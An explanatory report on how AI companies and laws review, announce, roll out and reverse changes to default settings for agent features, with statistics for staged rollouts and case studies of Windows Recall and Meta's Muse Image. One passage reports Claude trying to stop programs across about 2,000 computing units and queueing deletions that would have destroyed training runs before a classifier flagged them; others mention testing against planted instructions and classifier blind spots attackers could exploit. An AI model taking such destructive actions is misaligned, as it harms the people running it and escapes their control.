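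In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws. The framework has a lower threshold, which includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its safety report if new uses or integrations of a model raise the risk enough that the report's conclusions no longer hold.

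OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. A new default doesn't change those capabilities, so it probably wouldn't lead to an updated report.

Microsoft reviews products as well as models. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review in the year to June 2026. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software assigns the requirements that apply. More than 450 cases went through a stricter "Sensitive Use" review, which covers AI that could affect people's life opportunities, injure them or restrict their human rights. Over 30% of the Sensitive Use cases involved agents or similar features.

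Copilot Cowork needed the stricter review because it acts on a user's behalf. Its developers tested whether it resisted planted instructions, avoided harmful output and kept to its task. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks but gives no figures or baseline. The case study covers Cowork from a limited release in March to general availability in June, but not whether a later change, such as making its optional automatic actions the default, would need another review.

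At Google, reviewers of Chromium features do approve the default itself, but mainly for features that websites use.

Outsiders can seldom check what a company tested. Staufer and colleagues looked for public safety information on 30 agents at the end of 2025 and found none for 135 of the 240 entries they tried to fill in. Vendors had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just its underlying model, for only four of the agents. They may have tested the others privately, but regulators and customers can't use unpublished results to judge a default setting.

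### Legal duties that reach a changed product

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is also tied to the model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Anthropic has proposed a similar national rule that would require developers to update a model's published test results if they substantially modify it. Turning on a feature for more people doesn't modify the model, so neither rule is likely to apply.

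Facebook has a broader duty under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), which settled claims that the company had broken a 2012 FTC privacy order. According to the FTC, a judge entered the 2019 order in April 2020, and Facebook must now carry out a privacy review of "every new or modified product, service, or practice" before introducing it, and document its decisions. The law firm Kelley Drye (2019) notes that services posing a "material risk" to users' information need a deeper review.

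The word "practice" matters here because turning on a memory feature for everyone would change what Facebook does with people's information, even if no code changed. The duty would therefore almost certainly apply. But the order binds only one company, including its WhatsApp and Instagram services, and the review covers only privacy. An agent that deletes a user's only copy of a document may raise no privacy issue.

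Article 35 of the EU's GDPR requires a company to assess the impact on people before it processes personal data in a way likely to put their rights at high risk. Article 35(11) requires the company to check, where necessary, whether its processing still matches that assessment, at least when the risk changes. Extending memory from users who opted in to all users is a good reason to reopen the assessment, because it affects many more people, most of whom didn't ask for the feature. The regulation doesn't require the company to publish the result.

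| Process | What starts it | Would a default change start it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | A much more capable or riskier model, plus regular reports | No, though a regular report might mention it later |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A new or changed deployment that could cause severe harm | Only if it could cause harm on that scale |
| Microsoft's pre-release reviews | The release of a generative AI product or feature | Unclear from the Cowork case |
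| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Probably not |
| FTC order on Facebook | A new or modified product, service or practice | Almost certainly, for privacy |
| GDPR, Article 35(11) | A change in the risk from processing personal data | Yes, if the risk changes |

### A week's notice or 28 days

Advance notice gives people outside the company a chance to review the change themselves. Anthropic published its announcement about Claude Code on August 7, a week before the change. GitHub gave administrators 28 days' notice before its new global default took effect.

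| Default change | Notice |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, individual and Team plans | 7 days, then a message in the product |
| Most Claude apps, individual and Team plans | Announced on October 22 for "next week" |
| Claude Code, Enterprise plan | Plan announced 52 days ahead without a date, with a promise to notify administrators first |
| GitHub's global default for Copilot features | 28 days |
| Zendesk's AI agent tickets | 33 days for the first customers |

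Administrators need time to test a feature, consult colleagues and choose a setting for everyone. If they meet monthly, a 28-day period will usually include a meeting, but a seven-day period usually won't. Anthropic left Enterprise customers out of the August change to give administrators time to review it, but did not specify how long before the change it would email them.

An individual can change the setting in seconds but has to know about it first. Someone on holiday from August 7 to 14 would have missed the blog post but still seen the message in Claude Code when they returned. A clear message in the product therefore helps individuals more than three extra weeks' notice in a blog post they don't read.

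Outside researchers need the most time. Repeating Anthropic's experiment would take far longer than a week, and even a careful reading of the methods could take several days. A vendor could give them that time by publishing its evidence a month or two before the change, and could notify individuals when the change happens.

### Why a default change might need its own review

When Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, the models stayed the same. Testing them again would have produced much the same results, without showing who had stopped approving commands. Microsoft argues that evaluating individual models is less effective because the risk from agents increasingly depends on how a company combines and configures models and tools, and on what it permits them to do. Its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) adds that governance has to consider how models, tools, data and people interact.

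Microsoft does not propose a separate review for defaults, although a default is part of a product's configuration. The Kubernetes developers went further, requiring a feature to pass its full review before they turn it on by default.

The change can also expose many more people to the feature, as calculated earlier, and these new users may watch it less closely than those who opted in.

Mistakes also become correlated, so many people suffer the same one. Suppose there are 100 kinds of dangerous action, and agents attempt each kind 1,000 times a year. If users check the actions themselves and miss 11% at random, they let through about 110 of each kind, or 11,000 in total. A classifier that always misses the same 11 kinds also lets through 11,000, but these are all the attempts at those 11 kinds. An attacker who discovers one of the 11 can use it successfully against everyone who has the feature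 on.

Correlated mistakes are easier to repair because the vendor can correct one for everybody with a single update. But the vendor has to find the mistake first, so a reviewer should ask for the miss rate for each type of action as well as the overall rate.

A default becomes harder to reverse once people rely on it. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe that runs agents in auto mode to build and check web pages for more than 90 countries. It also reports that Garner Health no longer depends on hand-written lists of permitted commands. If Anthropic withdrew auto mode, presumably the Adobe team's agents would have to pause for approval and Garner Health would have to write lists again.

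Those companies chose auto mode, but people who get it by default can come to depend on it in the same way. Reversing the default would affect them first because they have no saved setting.

### Objections and replies

Reviewing a feature again when it becomes the default would be wasteful if the launch reviewers considered people who would never choose the setting and had evidence about them. Otherwise, the reviewers can reuse most of the launch review and examine only what the default changes. OpenAI expects to take this approach to safeguards, since most deployments need few new ones. A company with 2,500 reviews a year would have only 2% more if it also reviewed default changes for 50 autonomy features.

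Delay is a more serious problem when the new default is safer, as auto mode was for the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic also reports that Claude, while being used by its own staff, tried to stop programs across roughly 2,000 units of a computing system and had queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training in progress. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. While a review delays such a default, users go without that protection unless they turn it on themselves.

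How long a review can take depends on how likely the default is to be bad. Suppose that a bad default causes as much harm each week as a good one prevents, and that the review catches every bad one. If the default is good, the review costs users the benefit for as long as it lasts. If the default is bad, the review saves them from harm for as long as the fault would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The review is therefore worthwhile if:

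**chance that the default is bad > weeks of review ÷ (weeks of review + weeks a fault would go unnoticed)**

If a fault would go unnoticed for 20 weeks, a four-week review is worthwhile when there is more than a one-in-six chance that the default is bad. For a one-week review, the threshold is one in 21. Real reviews miss some faults, which raises both thresholds. This is a good argument for keeping the review short and starting it while the vendor is still testing, but a weak one for skipping it, especially where harm is slow to appear.

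A review that applied only to default changes would also give vendors a reason to avoid the opt-in stage. They could turn a feature on for everyone at launch, as Facebook did with Beacon, and there would be no change to review. The solution is to require a review whenever a feature will be on for people who haven't chosen it, including at launch.

Default changes are a good place for the review to start because anyone can tell whether a feature is about to be on for people who never chose it, whereas a company needs judgement to decide whether a classifier has become much weaker. The review should also cover new tools, new sources of data and weaker checks in features that are already on by default. Connecting an agent to a bank account, or adjusting a classifier so that it misses more dangerous actions, might do more harm than a new default.

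On balance, a default change needs its own review questions and a recorded decision, unless the launch review already covered them. It doesn't need a new department, because the same reviewers can do the work within the launch process.

### A workable review

The review should start if either of these is true:

- An autonomy feature will be on for people who have not chosen it.
- A feature that is already on by default will gain a new tool or source of data, or lose a check or a confirmation step.

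A vendor could identify these cases with one or two more questions on an intake form like Microsoft's. Changes that only add confirmation steps can go ahead without a review. If a vendor has to turn on a protection urgently during an attack, it can hold the review within a few days afterward.

The person who decides whether a feature should be on by default should not have a target for how many people use it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a useful model for the decision. According to OpenAI, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend different conditions or stronger safeguards, and the company's leaders then make the final decision. A reviewer of defaults needs the same options, because it is often wrong to approve or reject a feature that does several things as a whole.

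The reviewer then needs answers to six questions:

| Question | Evidence needed | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure:** How many more people and actions will be subject to the feature? | Users and actions before the change, and a forecast from a random sample of people who had not turned it on | The number of volunteers in the preview |
| **Comparator:** Is it better than what these people do now, and than other designs? | Harm and benefit in random groups with the old setting, the new one and, if possible, an alternative such as a sandbox | A comparison with no protection at all |
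| **Third parties:** Who else can it affect, and can they refuse? | Complaints and corrections from recipients, colleagues and customers, counted separately from harm to users | A survey of the feature's users |
| **Notice:** Will people know before it first acts? | A test of whether users can tell what is on and what it may do | The number of people who were sent an email |
| **Opting out:** Can people who don't want it easily refuse? | The opt-out rate compared with the choices of a random group that had to choose | A low opt-out rate alone |
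| **Reversal:** What can the vendor and the user undo, and how quickly? | A trial run of turning the feature off, and a list of actions that would remain done | The existence of an off switch |

Before the change, the vendor should write down its answers and the results that would have led it to keep the feature off. A regulator or large customer can then ask for that record instead of reconstructing the decision from blog posts.

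### An example: a browser agent with 10 million users

Suppose 10 million people use an agent in their web browser to compare products, fill in forms and write to companies. By default, the agent asks for the user's approval before every action that changes something. In a preview, 600,000 people turned on automatic approval, in which a classifier checks most actions instead. The agent still asks before every payment. The vendor now wants to make automatic approval the default.

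The vendor has run a good test. It randomly chose 100,000 people who had not joined the preview and turned on automatic approval for them for four weeks. Another 100,000 people kept getting prompts. In the first group, 4% turned the feature off. If everyone behaves the same way, about 9.6 million people will have it on after the change, 16 times as many as in the preview.

Staff who didn't know which group a case came from then counted the harmful actions in each group:

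| Kind of action | With prompts | With automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| The user can undo it, such as changing a draft or a shopping basket | 80 | 44 |
| It reaches someone else, such as sending a message or submitting a form | 30 | 62 |
| **Total** | **110** | **106** |

Automatic approval reduced mistakes that users can undo but increased mistakes that reach other people, and both effects are too large to be likely by chance. If the new default were applied to the 9.4 million people who had not joined the preview, every four weeks it would prevent about 3,400 mistakes of the first kind and add about 3,000 of the second. The vendor could truthfully announce that automatic approval caused slightly less harm overall, but the people who receive a wrong message or a false booking never agreed to the feature and can't turn it off.

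The answers on notice and opting out are also mixed. Half the test group closed the notice within two seconds. The vendor asked a third random group to choose between the two settings, and 15% chose prompts. Only 4% of the test group opted out, so about 11% of people, or roughly a million of the 9.4 million, would have a setting they would have refused if asked.

The vendor showed that it could reverse the change and bring back prompts for everyone within an hour, but it can't recall messages the agent has already sent. By the end of the test, 12% of the group had scheduled tasks to run while they were away. If prompts came back, those tasks would stop at the first one.

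The reviewer should approve automatic approval as the default for actions the user can undo, and refuse it for actions that reach someone else. The approval has these conditions:

1. The agent continues to ask before it sends, submits or buys anything.
2. The vendor first tests this mixed default for four weeks on a new random sample, and decides in advance what results would stop it.
3. The notice stays on the screen until the user presses either "Continue" or "Keep asking me", and both buttons are equally prominent.
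4. Accounts that a company manages stay on prompts for at least 28 days after the vendor notifies their administrators.
5. The vendor keeps the option to approve every action for at least a year, and tells people who schedule tasks what will happen to them if prompts return.
6. Removing another confirmation or connecting the agent to a new service starts a new review.

A new test is needed because the first one didn't cover the mixed default. It compared prompts for every change with automatic approval for most changes. With fewer prompts, people might read each one more carefully, or they might assume that the classifier has already checked everything and approve whatever appears. If harm to other people is no higher in the new sample than with prompts for every change, and mistakes that users can undo still fall, the vendor can go ahead. If that harm rises, automatic approval should stay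 opt-in while the vendor redesigns the prompts.

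## Rolling out, monitoring and reversing a new default

Before changing the default in Claude Code, Anthropic found that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. But even a good test can miss a fault that appears once in several million sessions, so a vendor should introduce a new default in steps and be able to reverse each one.

Take the earlier hypothetical product with 10 million users, of whom 9.7 million would keep the new default, and suppose that each has one session a week. The vendor could proceed as follows:

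1. Security specialists attack the feature before any ordinary user has it.
2. The vendor writes down which results would stop the rollout, and names someone who can stop it.
3. It turns the feature on for a random 1% of the people who have never chosen a setting.
4. It keeps a random 5% on the old setting as a holdback group until several months after the last step.
5. It widens the rollout only when the current group has had enough sessions to rule out an unacceptable rate of harm.

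The vendor also has to decide whether to randomly assign devices, people or whole companies. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes a test in which a streaming company assigned devices to the old and new versions. For an AI agent, assigning people or whole companies is better, because someone with a phone and a laptop might otherwise have both settings.

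### How large a step must be

Suppose that a harmful event occurs in a share *p* of sessions. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* sessions without a harmful event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore:

**highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of sessions**

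To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the vendor needs 300,000 sessions without a harmful event, which would take the 1% group just over three weeks. Even that may not be enough, because at that rate 9.7 million weekly sessions would produce about 97 harmful events a week.

The vendor can use the same formula to decide how fast to widen the rollout. If one step has no harmful events and the next has five times as many sessions, the next step could bring up to about 15 harmful events, whatever the size of the earlier step. The table assumes that each step lasts a week and that nothing goes wrong.

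| Share of users | Sessions in the week | Highest plausible rate if all are clean | Harmful events that rate would cause in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 15 |
| 5% | 485,000 | 1 in 162,000 | 12 |
| 20% | 1.94 million | 1 in 647,000 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 4.85 million | 1 in 1.6 million | 5.7 |
| 95% | 9.2 million | 1 in 3.1 million | |

A vendor that went straight from 1% to 95% after one week without an event could have as many as 285 events the next week. Whether 15 or 285 events is acceptable depends on the harm each one does, which is slight for a misnamed file and serious for a leaked medical record.

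A session counts as clean only if someone would have noticed any harm. If the vendor hears about one harmful session in ten, it needs 3 million sessions without a report to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000. The sessions also have to be reasonably independent. If a fault depends on how someone has set up their computer, 300 sessions from each of 1,000 people are closer to 1,000 observations than to 300,000.

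One harmful event doesn't have to end the rollout, but it raises the number of sessions required. The upper bound becomes about 4.7/*n* after one event and 6.3/*n* after two, so the vendor would need 474,000 or 630,000 sessions to exclude the same rate. The vendor has to fix the number of sessions in advance, because repeated attempts can produce a good result by chance. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the vendor runs ten batches of 300,000 sessions, there is a 40% chance that at least one batch will have no harmful events.

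### When to stop

For rare, serious events, such as an agent sending a confidential file to a stranger, the vendor can pause the rollout and investigate after a single confirmed case. More common mistakes also happen under the old setting, so the vendor has to compare users on the new default with those still on the old one.

The company will want to check the results continuously because, as *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) points out, people in an experiment suffer from a fault until the company ends the experiment. The statistical test has to allow for repeated checks, as in Uber's rollouts, and a simple running score does so.

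Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the vendor wants to know quickly whether the new default doubles the number of mistakes. If the default makes no difference, half of all mistakes should come from each group. If it doubles them, two-thirds should come from the new group. The vendor starts the score at 1, then multiplies it by 4/3 (two-thirds divided by a half) for each mistake in the new group and by 2/3 (one-third divided by a half) for each mistake in the old group. It stops the rollout if the score reaches 20.

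If the default makes no difference, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the vendor checks it. If the default doubles the mistakes, the score reaches 20 after about 53 mistakes on average. In the earlier example of a browser agent, 62 mistakes with automatic approval and 30 with prompts reached other people in four weeks. Under this rule, the vendor would have stopped that test early, probably in the third week.

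A rule like this needs complete data, so the vendor should also pause if its logging fails. The rule also needs a separate score for each kind of harm, since a fall in misplaced files could otherwise hide a rise in wrongly sent messages.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per 100,000 actions, by severity | Whether the agent does more damage | The rate falls if the agent takes many more trivial actions |
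| Overrides, such as interrupting the agent or undoing its work | Mistakes that users notice | Overrides also fall when users stop watching |
| Complaints, including those from people who aren't users | Harm that the vendor's logs miss | People can't complain about something they don't know happened |
| Opt-outs among people who know of the setting | Whether informed users want the feature | People who dislike a feature are more likely to look for the setting |

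Staff have to report the number of actions alongside harm per action, for the reasons given earlier. Overrides are the hardest measure to interpret. If users interrupt an agent half as often after three months, the agent may be making fewer mistakes, or users may be paying less attention. Staff can find out which by checking a random sample of the agent's work.

Opt-out rates should be calculated among users who know they can opt out. Suppose 2% of users turn a feature off, and a survey shows that 20% know they can. Only those who know can have opted out on purpose, so 10% of them did. This doesn't prove that 10% of all users would refuse, but the 2% rate is poor evidence of consent, because the 80% who don't know about the setting haven't agreed to anything by leaving it alone. Requiring a random group of users to choose would still give the best estimate of how many would refuse.

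### Windows Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, as a feature of its new Copilot+ PCs. Recall regularly saves screenshots, and an AI model on the PC makes them searchable, so a user can find a document or web page again by describing it. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Bows to Public Pressure, Disables Controversial Windows Recall by Default*, Recall was on by default, and users had to go through checkboxes to opt out.

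Directions on Microsoft writes that Recall had little or no external testing because Microsoft wanted the launch to be a surprise. People who obtained an early version soon found that it kept a large unencrypted database of what users did on their PCs. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) called the database trivially easy to steal.

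On June 7, Microsoft made Recall opt-in. It also encrypted the search database and required users to verify their identity with Windows Hello, its system for signing in with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Six days later it cancelled the broad preview planned for June 18 and said that volunteers in its Windows Insider testing programme would get Recall first. *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (Microsoft, 2024) contains both announcements.

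Microsoft spent the summer on a deeper redesign, which it described that September in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). Recall now processes the pictures in an enclave, a sealed area of memory that even programs with administrator rights can't enter. A security chip protects the encryption keys. A filter, on by default, is meant to leave out passwords and card numbers. Users can also remove Recall from Windows. Microsoft's own attack team tested the design for months, and an outside security firm reviewed it and ran its own attack test.

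The new version of Recall reached Insiders in November 2024 and owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, according to a timeline by the blogger Vivian Voss. Voss calls the April release general availability, but in July 2026 Microsoft still labelled Recall a preview in *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*. Recall stays off for each user of a PC until that user turns it on. On company-managed PCs, administrators can make Recall available but can't start saving pictures on an employee's behalf.

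The argument over Recall's security continued after the redesign. In March 2026 the researcher Hagenah reported to Microsoft that a malicious program running in the user's own account could obtain Recall's contents after the enclave had decrypted them. Microsoft replied that this was within Recall's documented design and not a vulnerability, as iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports. The two sides mainly disagree about whether Recall should withstand malware already on the PC. The question was fair, because Microsoft had said in 2024 that its time limits on access would restrict malware that tried to "ride along" with a user's sign-in. But Recall is opt-in, so any remaining weakness affects only people who chose to use it.

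Microsoft is also testing a more limited alternative, Context Vault. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* describes it as an app that people have to install themselves and fill by hand, and that takes no automatic screenshots.

### Meta's Instagram feature

Meta launched its image generator, Muse Image, on July 7, 2026. One feature let people put an adult's likeness in a new picture by naming that person's public Instagram account, even though that person hadn't chosen to use the AI. Account holders who objected had to opt out, and Meta didn't notify them when someone used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

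The feature was easy to use on someone who knew nothing about it. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* describes how a CNET reporter turned a colleague into a pirate in under a minute, and the colleague found out only when someone told her.

Objections came within two days. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that the actor Hannah Einbinder and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged people to opt out. Veiga (2026) reports in *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* that other users spread instructions for opting out.

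On July 10, about 77 hours after the launch, Meta withdrew the option to name other people's accounts. Meta's update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) said that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. Meta did not describe the withdrawal as a pause. Muse Image itself stayed in Meta's AI assistant and continued to power effects for Instagram Stories.

### Who noticed the problem

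| | Windows Recall | Meta's Instagram feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Who raised the alarm** | Security researchers and privacy experts | Users, journalists, privacy advocates and actors |
| **Time until the company acted** | 18 days after the announcement, 11 days before the planned release | 3 days after launch |
| **What the company could not undo** | Little, since ordinary customers didn't have it yet | Pictures that people had already made and downloaded |

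Meta reacted faster but did more lasting harm, because it had already released the feature. Android Authority's *Got a public Instagram account?* (2026) notes that opting out, or even making an account private, did not remove pictures that people had already made from that account. Meta did not mention deleting them when it withdrew the feature. Facebook had left users in much the same position when it withdrew Beacon.

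Outsiders found both problems, which might not have shown up in the statistics of a staged rollout. An early trial of Recall could have produced 300,000 clean sessions because no criminal had yet tried to steal the database. The 3/*n* bound applies to accidents that occur at a steady rate, but an attacker who finds a weakness can use it thousands of times in a day. Specialists should therefore test a feature by attacking it before the rollout begins.

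Even if Meta had first given its feature to a random 1% of users, they could still have named any adult's public account that hadn't opted out. A vendor has to limit whom a feature can affect as well as who can use it, for example by starting with accounts whose owners have agreed. Meta would also have needed to tell people when someone used their photos, or few of them would have known to complain. This seems feasible, since the legal site FindLaw says Instagram may already notify people when another account directly reuses their posts.

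Public reversals are also an incomplete record of faults. Anthropic returned some automated Claude Code runs to Manual mode after 17 days without giving a reason, so outsiders can't tell whether its monitoring had found a fault. Less noticeable faults, such as an agent misfiling documents, are unlikely to provoke a public campaign, so the vendor's own measurements matter most for them.

### Turning the feature off

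A vendor can change a setting on its servers in minutes, but it should decide beforehand what happens to everything that has built up around the feature.

**Stored data.** Turning off a memory feature can leave behind personal information that nobody uses but an attacker could still steal. Deleting it immediately may destroy something the user needs or evidence of what went wrong. A sensible order is to stop collecting and using the data at once, give people a few weeks to save what they want, and then delete the rest. If keeping the data is the danger, as with the first version of Recall, deletion should come sooner. On managed PCs, Microsoft deletes saved pictures when an administrator disables the policy that makes Recall available.

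**Work that depends on the feature.** In the browser example, 12% of the test group had scheduled tasks that would stop at the first permission prompt. If the same share of the 9.4 million people outside the preview had such tasks, over 1.1 million people would be affected. Stopping a task halfway can also cause harm, such as leaving a user without a room because the agent cancelled one hotel booking before making another. Unless the fault is urgent, the vendor should block new tasks first, let harmless running tasks finish and send each user a list of any tasks that were stopped.

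A vendor can treat people who chose the feature differently from people who got it by default only if it has recorded how each setting received its value. If its database stores only "on", it can't distinguish the 600,000 people who opted in to the browser agent from those who did nothing.

| How the setting got its value | What to do when reversing the default |
|---|---|
| The user turned it on | Leave it on and explain the fault, unless it endangers the user or other people |
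| The user never chose | Return to the old setting and say so in the product |
| The user turned it off | Leave it off, including if the vendor tries the new default again |

Some people will have pressed "Continue" on a notice about the new default. The vendor can count that as a choice if the notice was clear. If it is reversing the default because the notice misled people, it has to ask them again.

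Going back to prompts is also risky, because people who have worked without them for months may approve everything or look for a way to switch off all checks. The vendor can test for this during the rollout by bringing prompts back for a small random group and watching what they do. It then has time to improve the old setting before it needs to return to it.
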